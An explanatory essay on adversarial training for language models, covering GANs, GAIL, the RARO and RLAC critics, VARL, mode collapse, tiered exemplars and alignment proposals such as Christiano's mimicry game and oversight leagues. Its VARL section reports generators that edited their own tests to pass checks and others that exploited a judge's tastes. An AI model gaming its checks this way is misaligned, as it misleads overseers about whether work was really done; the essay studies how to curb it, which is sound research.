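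The generator also has to change slowly. If it jumped to the highest-scoring kind after every update, it would switch from comedies to adventures or mysteries and never settle. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator update with one generator update. Their proof that the process converges assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum each time and that training adjusts q directly in small steps. The proof doesn't cover real training, which adjusts the weights of two neural networks.

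### From images to behaviour

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the method to imitating an expert's behaviour. The simplest way to imitate an expert is to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation, but a learner trained this way makes small mistakes that lead it into situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger mistakes. In GAIL, the learner instead acts on its own, and a discriminator compares its pairs of situation and action with the expert's. The discriminator's output becomes the reward for reinforcement learning.

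"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid learning to move, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested, while direct copying never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On one simpler task, reaching for a target, direct copying needed less data than GAIL. GAIL used few demonstrations but a lot of practice, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

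Language models need the same kind of reward. In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes directly to the generator's weights, but in a language model, choosing a word is a discrete step that blocks the gradient. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the finished text.

### A critic that compares and may call a tie

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used only experts' answers to train language models to reason, with no program to check the results. In their method, RARO, one language model is both the generator and the judge, which they call the critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question, without being told which is which. It reasons in writing, then either picks one as the expert's or calls a tie.

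| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Calls a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

With the values used for mathematics, a critic with 52% confidence in its choice gets an average reward of 0.52 for choosing and 0.55 for calling a tie, so it should choose only when its confidence is at least 55%.

Cai and colleagues first considered a critic that reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "generator". As the generator improves, the two kinds of answer start to look alike, until each label is a 50/50 guess. The generator writes 16 answers per question, and the chance that 16 such guesses all agree is about one in 33,000. Nearly every group would therefore contain "winners" and "losers" chosen at random, and training would reinforce the noise. Showing the critic both an expert answer and a generated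 one lets it compare them. The tie option lets it give equal rewards to equally good answers, which leaves the generator unchanged.

Allowing ties and showing the critic more than one answer at a time both improved accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% when the critic was shown one answer at a time.

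| Task | Before training | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: make 24 from four numbers (1.5 billion parameters) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (7 billion) | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The mathematics results are less surprising than they look, because the expert's answer on DeepMath is just the correct final answer. Whenever the generator solves the problem, the two answers agree and a tie is the right verdict. A poem has no single correct answer, so the poetry result is more relevant to stories. The exemplars were about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 judged the results, so the 25% may include poems that appeal to a language model more than to readers.

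The trained critic can also choose among finished answers. Using it to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers per problem raised the larger model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure left the poems' win rate at 25.0%.

Training two roles made each step only 15% to 32% longer than with a checker, which was less than expected. But RARO needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its judgments are useful.

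### A critic that names the likeliest fault

*RLAC* (2025) describes a critic that reads the generator's text and names the claim most likely to be wrong, such as a date in a biography, instead of scoring the text. An external validator then checks the claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator 0 if the claim is false, and the reverse if it is true.

The argument for checking one claim is that a text is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct. A perfect critic would always find that claim, so checking it alone would give the same result as checking every claim.

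In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. Training the generator and the critic against each other raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. The share fell slightly at first, to 64.1%, because the untrained critic often objected to true claims. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and used 439,000 checks. Training against a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%.

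A further experiment with a smaller generator shows what training the critic adds.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator's verdicts replaced by random ones | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The frozen critic led to the highest share of correct claims, but this was partly because the generator wrote fewer claims. By the end, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic flagged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. The generator had learned to avoid the kinds of error the frozen critic detected.

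On programming tasks, the critic proposes test cases. Over three rounds, the frozen critic's success rate at exposing real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The final generators differed only modestly, solving 93.3% of problems against 92.1%.

This approach works only for faults that a validator can check. A critic of stories might object that a character who died in the second paragraph speaks in the ninth, and a validator could confirm it. If the critic objected that the ending was flat, checking that objection would require another judge of quality. The random-verdict result suggests that an unreliable validator would undo the benefit.

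### Combining a discriminator with another reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep an ordinary reward and add a discriminator trained on human demonstrations. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(output).

Suppose a generator writes code and can cheat by editing its own tests. These invented values compare multiplying with adding.

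| Output | Check | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Edited tests | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

If the reward is a sum, a generator that rarely solves the problem learns to cheat, because cheating gets twice the reward of an honest failure. Using a product instead leaves almost no reward for cheating once the discriminator detects it.

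The researchers tested VARL on arithmetic puzzles whose tests the generator could edit. With the ordinary reward alone, the generator abandoned the puzzles and edited the tests. With VARL, accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1% once the discriminator had trained on enough examples of it, even though 10% of the exemplars contained the cheat. A KL penalty didn't stop the cheating, which stayed above 96% at every strength they tried. An answer with edited tests can reuse most of the reference policy's wording, so its divergence stays low.

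In a second experiment, a generator learned to fix bugs in programs. Training on test results alone improved accuracy, but the generator rewrote whole programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones.

The story experiment is the closest to the running example. A language model supplied the first reward by choosing between a generated story and a human one written for the same prompt. The discriminator learned from 25,000 popular stories on Reddit. VARL raised the generated stories' win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, a stronger language model.

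Training on the language model's choices alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories became alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix. A discriminator can thus limit how far a generator exploits another judge's preferences, though it slightly lowers the win rate under that judge.

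### Cycling and loss of variety

Adversarial training is less stable than training against a fixed judge. A judge that sees only current outputs can lose its ability to recognise old tricks, and the generator can then return to them. Cai and colleagues saw this when they trained the judge only on the latest answers. After about 300 steps, the judge's reward swung violently, and it eventually rated every comparison a tie, which stopped the generator from learning. They added a replay buffer that stores all past answers and supplies half of the judge's training pairs. Training was then steady on mathematics, but the rewards still oscillated on poetry. Damani and colleagues also report that engineering effort reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

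A generator may also settle on a few kinds of output, which researchers call mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this happens when the generator trains too long between discriminator updates, as in the comedy example. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) attributes it to the objective itself, arguing that the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves in practice like the KL divergence of the generator from the exemplars. That divergence is an average over the generator's outputs, so it heavily penalises outputs unlike any exemplar but only mildly penalises leaving some kinds out. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* likewise calls GAIL "inherently mode-seeking".

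The VARL stories were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, because a discriminator that keeps up with the generator can treat an overused tone as a sign of machine writing. Adversarial training may therefore produce less variety than the exemplars have, but more than training against a fixed judge would.

### Authorship and the ceiling

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two sources, whether or not readers care about it. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. They then had a language model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only the description. Training became steadier and the other reward rose higher. The description now determines what the generator imitates, so if it leaves out pacing, the discriminator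 can't reward better pacing.

A discriminator trained to recognise human work can also reward outputs that look human but aren't good. When its score was the only reward in the bug-fixing task, the generator learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve.

At best, training would make the generator reproduce the distribution of the human stories. It would then win half its comparisons with them and write weak stories as often as people do. The 22% and 25% win rates are still well below that limit. A checkable reward can raise the limit, because it ranks outputs that the discriminator scores as equally human.

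### Exemplars in several tiers

RARO and VARL treat all their exemplars as equally worth imitating. If readers have sorted the exemplars into tiers, the simplest change is to imitate only the good ones. This raises the best quality the generator can reach by imitation, but leaves far fewer examples. Goodfellow and colleagues note that training a discriminator to its optimum on a finite dataset leads to overfitting. A discriminator that had memorised 50 good stories would reject every new story, however good.

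The other tiers can help if the judge learns four classes: poor, fair, good and generated. With equal numbers of each, the optimal judge gives

P(good | x) = p_good(x) / [ p_poor(x) + p_fair(x) + p_good(x) + q(x) ],

and the other classes have the same denominator. Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels it, which leaves two useful ratios.

- Good to generated is p_good/q. This is the ordinary GAN signal, and it becomes uninformative once the generator matches the good tier.
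- Good to poor is p_good/p_poor. The generator's distribution has dropped out, so this signal remains. Traits that are equally common in both tiers, such as signs of human authorship, cancel.

A developer could reward the generator with

log( p_good/q ) + λ · log( p_good/p_poor ).

Training has no reason to change the generator further once this total is the same for every output it writes, which happens when

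q(x) is proportional to p_good(x) · [ p_good(x)/p_poor(x) ]^λ.

The generator matches the good tier when λ = 0, and a larger λ moves it beyond the good tier, towards whatever distinguishes good stories from poor ones. The formula is the same as for training with a KL penalty, where the good tier is the reference policy and 1/λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose comedies make up 20% of the good tier but only 5% of the poor one.

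| Kind of story | Good tier | Poor tier | Generator at λ = 1 | Generator at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure | 50% | 60% | 28% | 2% |
| Mystery | 30% | 35% | 17% | 1% |
| Comedy | 20% | 5% | 54% | 96% |

If readers do find comedies better, a moderate λ improves the average story. But if the poor tier has few comedies only by chance, the generator is exploiting an accident of the labels. Tiers raise the quality the generator can reach by bringing back a fixed judge of quality, which also brings back overoptimisation. The first term still gives some protection, because it strongly penalises outputs that are rare in the good tier.

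Tiers also complicate training a critic like RARO's, which is rewarded for picking the exemplar. If the exemplar is only fair and the generator's story is better, the critic is rewarded for the wrong verdict. It would be safer to compare the generator's stories only with good exemplars and to use the lower tiers in separate pairs, such as good against fair. If the same kinds of writers supplied every tier, the critic cannot solve those pairs by recognising the kind of writer, so it has to learn something about quality.

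### Evaluators and agents in AI alignment

Paul Christiano considered a version of this game as a way to train AI systems safely in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the website Arbital. Hugh, a person, and Arthur, an AI system, both attempt a task, and Eva, an evaluator, guesses which attempt is whose. Arthur is rewarded for passing as Hugh, as in a GAN. Unlike in a GAN, Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, though he must always complete the task.

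In the story, Hugh, the human author, would drop habits that the generator can't copy and look for a way of writing well that it can. This addresses the problem of authorship by changing the exemplars as well as the generator. Hugh can do this only if he understands what Eva, the judge, looks for. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a companion essay, points out that Eva could settle on her model before Hugh writes, so that he could inspect it.

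Christiano argues that Arthur is safe because it only predicts what would pass for Hugh's work, rather than optimising for consequences in the world, and Hugh would be very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. But Arthur learns only what both Arthur and Hugh can do in a way that Eva can't tell apart, which may be much less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, together they can't move. Christiano proposes building up from this shared ability in stages but is unsure how often that would work. He also notes that Eva and Arthur need to be about equally capable, as GAN experiments show.

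An oversight league, an idea from 2022, instead aims to keep the evaluator ahead of the agent. The two keep trying to game each other, but the evaluator gets extra training signals that the agent doesn't. The agent's attempts keep supplying negative examples, which should make the evaluator's model of human preferences more and more accurate.

The main objection is that many different evaluators may fit the same initial examples, and the contest may not select the one people want. It is often easier to observe what makes someone press a "like" button than what they actually prefer. Suppose the readers who chose the good stories skimmed the endings. One evaluator might reward stories that are good throughout, and another might reward stories that seem good to someone who skims. Both would accept all the initial examples and reject the generator's early attempts. More rounds of the contest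 would not favour the first evaluator, because the only positive examples were chosen by readers who skimmed.
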